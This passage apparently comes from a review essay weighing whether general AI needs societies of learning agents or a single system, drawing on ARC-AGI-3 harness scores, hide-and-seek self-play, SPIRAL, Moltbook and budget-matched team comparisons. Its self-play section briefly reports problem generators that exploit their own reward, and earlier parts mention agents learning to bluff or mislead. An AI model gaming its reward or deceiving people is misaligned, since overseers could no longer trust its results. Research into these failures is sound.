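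Meulemans and colleagues also extend AIXI by having the agent consider whole universes that contain it. They use reflective oracles to prove that such agents can predict one another consistently. These agents favor universes that take shorter programs to describe. A universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program than one with two very different agents, so each agent expects from the start that others may think as it does.

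The theory therefore now covers a single agent that can act competently among equally capable agents. Meulemans and colleagues grant that human data followed by single-agent reinforcement learning has worked very well for mathematics and programming. But they also favour the collective route for social abilities beyond those found in human data, arguing that "training must move into multi-agent environments".

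This claim of necessity is limited. AGI has to match people, and human data contains plenty of negotiation, friendship and deceit. An agent might need other AIs to learn to deal with millions of fast-moving programs, yet handle an ordinary person's social life without them. Meulemans and colleagues support the claim by pointing out that social life by definition involves several agents. This makes the claim plausible, but they do not test it, and their argument leaves open whether the other agents have to be AIs.

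### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind asked what might produce general intelligence in an agent with limited memory and time. They suggested that we can understand every ability associated with intelligence as a means of getting as much reward as possible from the environment. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. An agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects might eventually have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, or set up a company.

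They also conjecture that agents that learn by trial and error would in practice acquire such abilities in a rich enough environment. They offer no guarantee of how quickly this would happen.

Researchers have often defined social intelligence as an equilibrium between several players. Silver and colleagues instead take the perspective of one agent and treat the others as part of its environment. An agent that can predict and influence other agents will usually earn more reward. If the environment calls for bluffing, for example, a good learner will learn to bluff. It may even do better than it would in equilibrium, because it can exploit other agents' mistakes.

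Their theory centres on a single learner but doesn't settle what else the environment has to contain. They argue that intelligence in some form doesn't depend on the details of the environment, since human brains develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. But all those brains developed in *some* culture, so the example suggests only that it makes little difference which society a child grows up in. It leaves open whether a child could develop these abilities without a society.

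Their main artificial example has a similar limitation. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, mastered Go, chess and shogi with no reward except for winning or losing. It learned by playing against itself, so the reward was enough only because its opponent kept improving too.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and says Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism has some merit, because one can make a reward for almost any behaviour, so it would be trivial to claim that some reward produces each ability. Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and make the stronger claim that many simple rewards would each produce most of the abilities. This claim is not trivial, but games are a rather small test of it.

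Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that maximising reward explains abilities such as language and social intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object more narrowly to scalar reward, which combines everything an agent cares about into a single number. An agent with several separate rewards would still be one agent, so their objection, even if correct, does not rule out the single-system route.

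Replying from the collective side in *Reward is Enough for Collective Artificial Intelligence*, Cotton (2023) thinks that a reasonably impressive collective intelligence is nearer and more feasible than the very powerful learners Silver and colleagues seem to need. This claim about timing is close to the efficiency claim and doesn't imply that such learners are impossible.

A more technical difficulty, which Meulemans and colleagues identify, is that standard reinforcement learning relies on the environment staying the same, and it doesn't when other agents are learning too. They note that the most impressive results with several learners come from pure competition or pure cooperation, whereas most of human life mixes the two. It is correct to define other agents as part of the environment, but current methods don't handle that kind of environment well.

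### Human text as stored culture

Silver and colleagues doubted that an agent could learn enough from a fixed dataset. They wrote that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. This resembles the argument that data run out. Developers have since trained language models first on an enormous amount of human text and then with reinforcement learning on particular tasks.

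Text written by people gives a model much of what it would otherwise have to discover. Arithmetic, for instance, took people thousands of years to develop, but a child learns it in a few years because others wrote it down and teach it. A model can start from the same written record, so it receives what a society has produced without having to live in one.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, explain what such a model inherits by comparing it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into a single number. A language model similarly condenses a vast body of text, losing some of the detail, and can then rearrange it in new ways. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is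 drawing indirectly on the work of thousands of earlier applicants, and of the people who rated the model's answers during training.

Farrell and colleagues would reject the way the single-system case uses this account. They think it is a mistake to regard large models as agents, and that making them larger won't turn them into AGI. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, describes language models more as a new form of information retrieval than as minds. *AI as Social Technology* (2026) argues that calling them self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. But Farrell and colleagues grant that an artificial system could in principle one day do what an intelligent agent does, since human brains do this.

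A defender of the collective route can correctly reply that a language model still depends on a society, because it learns from what people have written. But that society is human, and the two routes disagree about whether AGI needs a society of AIs. A doctor also learned nearly everything she knows from other people, and we still say that she herself can treat the patient.

The reply is stronger if models never stop borrowing from people. Farrell and colleagues stress that models depend on tens of thousands of human raters and on users who know how to prompt them. If a model stayed useful only while people kept correcting it, one might say that the general intelligence belonged to the model and the people together. Reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming weakens this version of the reply, because a program can often check the answers. It is harder to do without people in fields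 such as advice or fiction, where only they can judge the result.

Farrell and colleagues also expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new, so they suggest building "society-like" groups of different models that debate one another. We can use this expectation to test the single-system case, since a model that only retrieves and rearranges culture should do badly on problems whose answers are not already in that culture.

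### What single models could do by September 2026

ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of general intelligence, tries to create such situations with problems that are easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that, to calibrate ARC-AGI-2, the organisers had between two and ten members of the public attempt each puzzle without training, and kept only puzzles that at least two people solved. Official scores come only from puzzles kept out of public view, which are less likely to have been in a model's training data.

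ARC-AGI-3 replaces single puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported very different scores for the same model under two harnesses.

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored as high as 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning, as Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol,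 an earlier OpenAI model. Sol got that score with the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness gives the model another agent to work with. At the same reasoning setting, better memory alone raised Astra's score by about 36 points, so its earlier failures were not evidence that a single model needs others to keep track of a problem for it.

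Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra invented shorthand for the state of a game and for multi-step plans. In another set-up, where it could write and run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another for combat and a third for moving patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened.

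This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only retrieve what people have written. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues listed what intelligent agents can do, including building new models of the world and revising them as evidence comes in, and judged AI systems to be very far from doing so. Astra does both in these games. Their list also included designing new goals, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test because each game has a fixed goal for the player to discover.

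Astra still has clear weaknesses. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, and Astra falls well short of that. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. That is better than Sol's 65.7%, but Astra still misses more than a quarter of the possible score on tasks that are much closer to an ordinary job than a game is.

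### Why high scores don't settle the matter

When Astra could keep its own reasoning, it handled the unfamiliar situations in ARC-AGI-3 about as well as people do. If AI systems could become general only by living among other AIs, we would expect a model that learned mainly from human text to get stuck in such situations. The result doesn't refute that claim, but it leaves defenders with fewer abilities that they can say a single system will never have.

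Refuting the multi-agent view would require an AGI, and ARC Prize explicitly does not claim that Astra is one. The games are small and deterministic, with fixed rules and no opponents that learn. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that an agent can negotiate or otherwise handle the mixture of cooperation and conflict for which Meulemans and colleagues think multi-agent training is necessary.

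How OpenAI trained Astra is also uncertain, because the scores measure only what the model can do. If its training included copies of itself as opponents or graders, a defender of the training claim could say that other agents were involved, though such copies would hardly meet Lee and colleagues' conditions for a society.

Astra's failures alone don't support the collective route either. A model that can't finish a task on a computer may lack memory, practice or accurate vision, and a better single model might have all three.

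## Does living among other agents make an agent more general?

Agents that train among others usually become better at dealing with them. The training claim requires more, because an AGI also has to manage tasks unrelated to its former opponents. In 2018 Sutskever called the transfer of skills to such tasks the biggest open question about self-play. Researchers have since studied it in video games, simulated worlds and language models.

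Their results are hard to interpret because agents that train among other agents also tend to train in varied surroundings and with a great deal of computation. Either of these might make an agent more general even if it trained alone.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, describe a game that OpenAI ran in simulated rooms with movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. At every moment the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, while the seekers scored the opposite. Seekers could not move for the first 40% of each match, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents earned nothing for touching the boxes or ramps, but they learned to use them in stages:

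1. Seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million matches, hiders pushed boxes together into shelters and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. About 10 million matches later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million matches in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.
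6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

This is a clear autocurriculum, since each new strategy counters the one before. Baker and colleagues thought it would probably stop there, because the game has a limited number of strategies.

To test whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything more general, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks in the same simulator and compared them with two other groups: agents that started from scratch, and agents that had first explored alone, rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely met. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and putting boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the explorers at keeping count of boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. They learned to build a shelter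 around a cylinder a little more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, and ended up no better at it.

The shelter result is surprising because hiders build shelters in the game. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with everything else they had learned to be easy to reuse. They also tested agents saved at different stages of training. Agents from later stages had better memory, but their skill at handling objects in the new tasks did not consistently rise with their progress in the game.

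The solitary explorers make this a better test than most, since they show what an agent can learn in the same world without opponents. The small difference on three tasks is some evidence that the opponents helped. But the six stages also depended on the variety of the world and the amount of training experience. When Baker and colleagues varied the rooms and objects less, fewer stages appeared. When they cut the amount of experience used for each update to a quarter, training never reached the fourth stage. The agents were also copies of one network, though agents with separate networks went through the same stages after more experience.

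### Larger populations and more varied tasks

DeepMind trained a population of agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game in the first-person shooter Quake III. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) reports that the agents saw only the screen and the score, and that each developed its own internal rewards to supplement the rare reward of winning. In a large tournament, they won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. Being a good teammate is a broader skill than beating a familiar rival, but the tournament tested the agents on the game they had trained on, so it doesn't show whether they could do anything else.

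AlphaStar, which Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2019, has the same limitation. It played the strategy game StarCraft II at Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its training league included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, which helps stop a population from cycling through the same strategies. AlphaStar also relied heavily on human games. It learned to imitate them before it entered the league, and imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players.

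XLand, a DeepMind project from 2021, went much further in testing agents on unfamiliar tasks. Its software generated 3D worlds and games for one, two or three players, and chose games that were neither too easy nor too hard for each agent. Each of the final agents had trained on about 3.4 million different tasks. They could make a reasonable attempt at games they had never seen, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents were general within the simulator, but other players were only one source of that generality. An agent that has practised millions of well-chosen tasks might do well on a new one even if it has met very few opponents.

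*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook et al., 2024) tested cultural accumulation more directly. Each generation of agents could watch the previous one while also exploring for itself. The tasks were small, such as remembering a sequence or finding a short route between several places. Generations that balanced imitation with exploration outperformed a single agent with as much experience as all of them combined. That control makes this the best of the older evidence that learning from others can help. It supports the efficiency claim, but it doesn't show that agents become more general, because the tests used the same kind of task the agents were learning.

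### SPIRAL: from poker to mathematics

Language models allow a harder test of transfer, because researchers can train them on games and then test them on other subjects. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with only three cards) and a simple negotiation over wood and gold. A single model played both sides and received a reward only at the end of a game, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They then tested it on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning.

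Playing both sides creates a technical problem, because one side may have a built-in advantage. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting an average from each result:

A = R − b

Here R is the result of the game, b is a running average of past results for that game and side, and A determines how strongly training reinforces what the model did. Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, because the first player was expected to win. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

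Liu and colleagues compared self-play with imitation, in which a model learned from 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average percentage scores over the eight tests.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
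| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first row's gain of more than ten points is impressive because the model had practised no mathematics. But imitation, with no opponent adapting to the model, produced over half of that gain. A model trained only on Kuhn poker reached 43.4, so adding the other two games raised the score by only about one point.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the model's copy with other opponents, which is the closest they came to isolating the effect of an opponent that learns. Training against random moves collapsed, while training against a fixed language model worked for a while and then levelled off. The model's win rate against one such opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%, whereas in self-play it stayed close to 50% because both sides improved together. This fits the autocurriculum argument. However, a model that loses every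 game learns very little at first, and a developer could have replaced Gemini with a stronger opponent once the model could beat it. The comparison therefore shows that it is bad to keep one opponent forever, but not that the opponent must learn.

To investigate why poker would help with algebra, Liu and colleagues had another language model look for patterns of reasoning in games and in mathematical solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because few algebra problems call for them. Both methods were presumably in the model's training text, so the games may have taught it to use methods it had already learned.

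The last two rows of the table also suggest that the games mostly bring out abilities that a raw model has but uses badly. Models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. If self-play were adding a new general ability, we would expect it to help these models more.

### What happened when others ran it

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's official code on the smallest Qwen model. Scores rose from 65.8% to 71.0% on one set of mathematics problems, stayed at 10% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, and fell from 50% to 45% on another competition. The average gain across the eight tests that Liu and colleagues used was about 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and half of it came from a single test. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and competition tests contain so few questions that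 two answers can move a score by five points. Still, their rerun suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the details of the experiment.

In their version, the instructions for both the games and the mathematics problems include reasoning step by step and putting the final answer in a marked box. A raw model often fails to follow such instructions, so practice with tic-tac-toe could raise its mathematics score just by teaching it to answer in the expected form. It is hard to say how much of the gain this explains.

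Winning alone doesn't show whether a model has learned something useful only in poker, such as "King beats Queen", or something useful almost anywhere, such as "list the cases and compare their expected values". Feng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 read the games and give more weight to those in which the model reasoned abstractly and built on its earlier conclusions. The average gain over the eight tests then rose to about 10 points. This increase came from a stronger model's opinion about what would transfer, rather than from the opponents, which supports Sutskever's doubts about how well skills from self-play transfer.

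In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used SPIRAL as a baseline, training a version of Qwen3-4B that could already reason. SPIRAL raised the model's average over seven tests from 60.7% to 63.8%, but the whole gain came from two tests, and the rest hardly changed or fell slightly. MARSHAL's own method added a cooperative card game, and the resulting model averaged 62.8% when working alone, slightly less than the SPIRAL-trained model. In systems where several agents debate or work together, MARSHAL training raised the average by up to 3.5 points. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if games with other agents mainly taught a model to work with other agents.

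### One model as its own teacher

Other methods use no opponent. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes how R-Zero divides one base model into a challenger and a solver. The challenger learns to write problems at the edge of the solver's ability, and the solver learns to solve them, without any human-written tasks. Agent0 does the same for tasks that require tools.

Self-Questioning Language Models, which *SPADE* (2026) summarises, trains a model given only a topic. The model invents problems and tries each one several times, taking its most common answer as correct. It earns a reward for inventing problems that it solves only some of the time. The model thus gives itself the steady supply of suitably difficult problems that, according to the training claim, only other learners can provide.

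The supply does not last, however. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) notes that such systems often level off or collapse after a few rounds. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a related method improved Qwen3-4B for three rounds, and three more rounds added very little. Researchers have found several causes:

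- The problem generator can learn to cheat. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the plateau in long runs to a generator that exploits its own reward instead of writing better problems.
- New problems may be new only on the surface. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that training can return to old kinds of problem from one round to the next, and that problems with different wording may require the same reasoning.
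- Errors can go unnoticed. A model that takes its own majority answer as correct will confidently learn from its mistakes.

A model that only talks to itself does stop improving, so a defender of the training claim could take these failures as support. Some researchers have turned to populations in which separate groups of models evaluate one another's work. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* argues that a system needs a filter on what enters training and a reward anchored in reality. Other agents are one possible source of both, as are a program that checks whether code runs and a library of documents. SPICE, for example, has the model base its problems on outside documents, according to *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026).

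A society of models with the same blind spots could be as isolated as a single model. So these experiments are better evidence that a learner needs outside information than that it needs other agents.

### Moltbook: a crowd that didn't learn

Unlike these experiments, Moltbook had an enormous number of agents interacting in public. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied everything posted on the platform from its launch until 8 February 2026, less than two weeks later. Moltbook had more than two million registered agents, of which 38,830 wrote the 290,251 posts in the study. The paper defines socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by its continued interaction with other agents.

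They used software to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then looked for socialisation in several ways. First they compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts. Most agents changed little, and the most active changed least. Agents were as likely to move away from the average Moltbook post as towards it.

Next they tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided an agent's posts into groups of ten, identified the most and least popular in each group, and checked whether the next ten were more like the popular ones. They then shuffled the votes and repeated the calculation to see what chance alone would produce. The real and shuffled results were almost identical.

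They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If the exchange had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been closer to the post it commented on. They were no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

The agents also did not agree on whom to listen to, and the most influential accounts changed from day to day. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking for influential users or notable posts. Of these, 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts. Li and colleagues conclude that scale and dense interaction are not enough to produce socialisation.

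The interaction was perhaps less dense than it looked. For *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), Dube, Zhu and colleagues collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents over 23 days. The most active 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments. Almost half the comments contained little beyond greetings, promotion or stock phrases. A typical agent therefore had far less to learn from its neighbours than the totals suggest.

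### Why fixed weights make a weak test

Dube and colleagues also inspected OpenClaw, the software that runs most Moltbook agents. Before an agent writes anything, OpenClaw gives a language model a file describing the agent's identity, along with its instructions, stored notes and some recent material from the platform. These inputs largely determine the output. Apparent learning from other agents is often just a response to text in the model's current input, and it may disappear when that text is removed.

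As in Generative Agents and Project Sid, nothing that happens on Moltbook retrains the model behind an agent. The agent's notes can improve, but its weights stay the same, so Moltbook doesn't test the training claim, which is about the learner itself.

The failure to find socialisation is therefore weak evidence against the training claim. It is stronger evidence about agents that rely on notes, since even these could have changed their topics in response to votes and apparently didn't. Li and colleagues also measured what agents wrote about rather than what they could do, and an agent might have learned a better way to find software bugs without changing the subjects it wrote about.

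SPIRAL's model does change its weights, but it trains only against a copy of itself, for 400 steps. The hide-and-seek agents also changed their weights, but their environment allowed only a handful of strategies. The training claim is about agents that keep learning in a large population and a rich world, and each of these experiments lacks at least one of those conditions.

### What a decisive experiment would compare

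A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks in the same world, varying only which other agents, if any, each copy lives among.

| Group | Company | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Many agents with separate weights and goals, all learning | The effect of the whole arrangement |
| Frozen company | Saved versions of those agents, which no longer learn | Whether the others have to keep adapting |
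| Self-teaching | A problem generator that adapts to the learner | Whether adaptive problems are enough without rivals |
| Varied tasks | None, but an equally wide range of fixed tasks | How much variety achieves by itself |

If the society did better than the frozen company but no better than the self-teaching model, the benefit would come from problems that adapt, regardless of what supplies them. If it beat all three, other learners would contribute something the substitutes lack.

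The researchers would have to decide what counts as equal computation. Ten agents that each train as long as a lone learner use ten times as much computation in total, so a fair test of the efficiency claim would give the lone learner the whole society's budget. The training claim predicts that a lone learner eventually stops improving however much computation it gets, so testing it would require several budgets, each much larger than the last. If the society stayed five points ahead at every budget, it would merely be more efficient. The training claim would be supported if the lone learners levelled off well below human ability while the society kept improving.

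All the copies should learn the exam's format before the experiment starts, so that nobody mistakes tidier answers for better reasoning. They should take the exam outside the shared world, without their notes, and it should cover both social tasks and tasks such as physics or repairing software. Agents from a society would probably do better at negotiation, which is useful but expected. If they also did better at physics, across several runs and with different starting models, that would be much better evidence that living among other agents had made them more general.

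## Do many agents outperform one agent given the same resources?

Even if living among other agents teaches an agent nothing, a group might do things that none of its members can do alone. The composition claim depends on this, and the efficiency claim also requires that the group use no more resources than a single agent. Groups normally use more, so when they outperform a single agent, the extra resources may be the whole reason.

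### Votes and hand-offs

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Overall accuracy falls from about 84% to about 77% if all five agents share a single answer half the time, perhaps because they learned it from the same web pages. In those cases the vote is only as good as one agent. Even a million agents would be right at most 85% of the time, because a shared answer is wrong 30% of the time however many agents give it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calls this kind of limit a shared-failure floor.

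Voting can also lower accuracy. If five independent agents were each right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 32% of the time. But if a program can check the answers, no vote is necessary, because one right answer among the five is enough. If each agent is right 70% of the time, at least one of them is right in 99.8% of cases.

Dividing a task among agents adds hand-offs that can fail. If a job passes through twenty hand-offs and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A single agent also makes mistakes over twenty steps, but it doesn't have to explain its work to another agent. Division therefore works best when the parts need little communication, or when something catches the failures. For example, if five independent agents attempted each hand-off and decided the result by majority vote, the chain would succeed about 98% of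 the time.

Dividing a task very finely can work very well. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by treating each step as a separate subtask. For an even chance of doing this, a system can fail at no more than about one step in 1.4 million.

The arithmetic of voting applies equally to five runs of one model. A fair comparison therefore lets the single agent make several attempts too, as long as the attempts don't communicate.

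### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial team in which a lead agent plans the research and sends out subagents, which search in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. When asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

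The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic says agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a lone agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". It does not report how well Opus 4 would have done alone with as many tokens as the team.

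A lone agent may not be able to use such a large budget well, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's system cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Subagents each have their own window and pass on only what seems important. Dividing the work therefore helps, though it would help less if the model had a larger window or better notes.

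Early versions also wasted a lot of effort. Some started 50 subagents for a simple query. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic considers most programming less suitable for teams of agents than research is, because fewer parts of a programming task can be done in parallel.

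### Gains and losses by type of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared lone agents with teams in 260 set-ups, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Lone agents and teams had the same tools and the same maximum number of steps in total. The teams came in four kinds:

- independent, where agents never communicate and a program simply joins their outputs together
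- centralised, where an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it
- decentralised, where all the agents discuss the task with one another
- hybrid, where an orchestrator is in charge but agents can also talk among themselves

The table gives the lone agents' average score on each benchmark, and how far the best and worst kinds of team scored above or below it in relative terms.

| Benchmark | Lone agent | Best team | Worst team |
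|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
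| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average difference across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but this average hides differences between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, a lone agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

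Independent teams did worst on five of the six benchmarks, but this is weak evidence about voting, because the program that joined their outputs didn't take a vote. Kim and colleagues also estimate that, despite the equal limit on steps, teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a lone agent for the same performance. The losses in PlanCraft are therefore more convincing than the gains in finance, some of which may come from the extra tokens.

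### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined what goes wrong inside teams. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Cemri and colleagues analysed more than 1,600 records of teams at work in seven popular frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure, in three classes:

- Flaws in the system's design include ambiguous specifications, unclear roles and missing constraints.
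- Misalignment between agents includes breakdowns in communication, conflicting objectives and different beliefs about the state of the work.
- Gaps in verification include inadequate checks of the output, or none.

Only the second class is specific to teams. A single agent can also misread a vague specification or stop without checking its work, so having several agents doesn't explain all 14 kinds of failure.

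An earlier version of the study covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the study tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but that these were not enough. According to the later version, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation.

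### When the lone agent gets the same budget

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine published studies to find out how much the results depend on what the agents are compared with. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five copies of the model that debated one another scored 71.5%. A simple vote over the five answers the copies gave before the debate scored 74.7%, so debating used more computation and made the result worse.

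The same pattern appeared elsewhere. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt, but in 53 of these it did no better than a lone model that answered several times. In 474 comparisons where the lone model had several attempts or a matched budget of some kind, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not beat the lone model in 74% of cases. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the nine studies are not a random sample. Six are sceptical audits, and one is the study by Kim and colleagues, so its results count in both places.

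Another of the nine provides a theoretical reason to expect a lone agent to win. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here Y is the right answer, C is everything the lone agent can read, M is a message written from C, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If an agent reads a long file and sends a colleague a summary, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the file does. An agent that makes perfect use of the file will therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the summary.

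Real models don't make perfect use of what they read, and a summary can be easier to use even though it contains less information. Tran and Kiela therefore tested the prediction on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

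| Limit on thinking tokens | Lone agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

A limit of 100 tokens leaves little room for reasoning, so the first row matters little. The single agent led by three points with 1,000 tokens, and the two were nearly equal with 10,000. Tran and Kiela also replaced some of the text with random tokens. The single agent was still ahead when 30% was replaced, but a team that worked in sequence was clearly ahead at 70%. This supports their view that teams help when one agent can't make good use of the information it is given.

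*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found a similar result with equal numbers of calls to the model. It used an evolutionary search to improve either one agent or a team that included a planner. The single agent gained 9.7 points and the team 11.2, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even when the team used two to three times as much computation, it only tied with the single agent.

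In most of these tests every agent sees the same question, so no agent can tell the others anything they couldn't work out themselves. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested agents that had different evidence. Five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates, and each saw only part of the evidence. The part they all shared pointed to the wrong candidate, so they could find the right one only by pooling what they knew privately. They chose correctly 18% of the time, worse than random guessing, while one copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. In only 6% of cases did every agent mention everything it privately knew. A stronger model might share information better, but this one did far better when a single copy had all the evidence.

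### Ten teams of ten

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists two more conditions under which communication could help: an outside check that reliably accepts good changes and rejects bad ones, and agents that make different mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested teams with an outside check in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* and found the best evidence in favour of teams.

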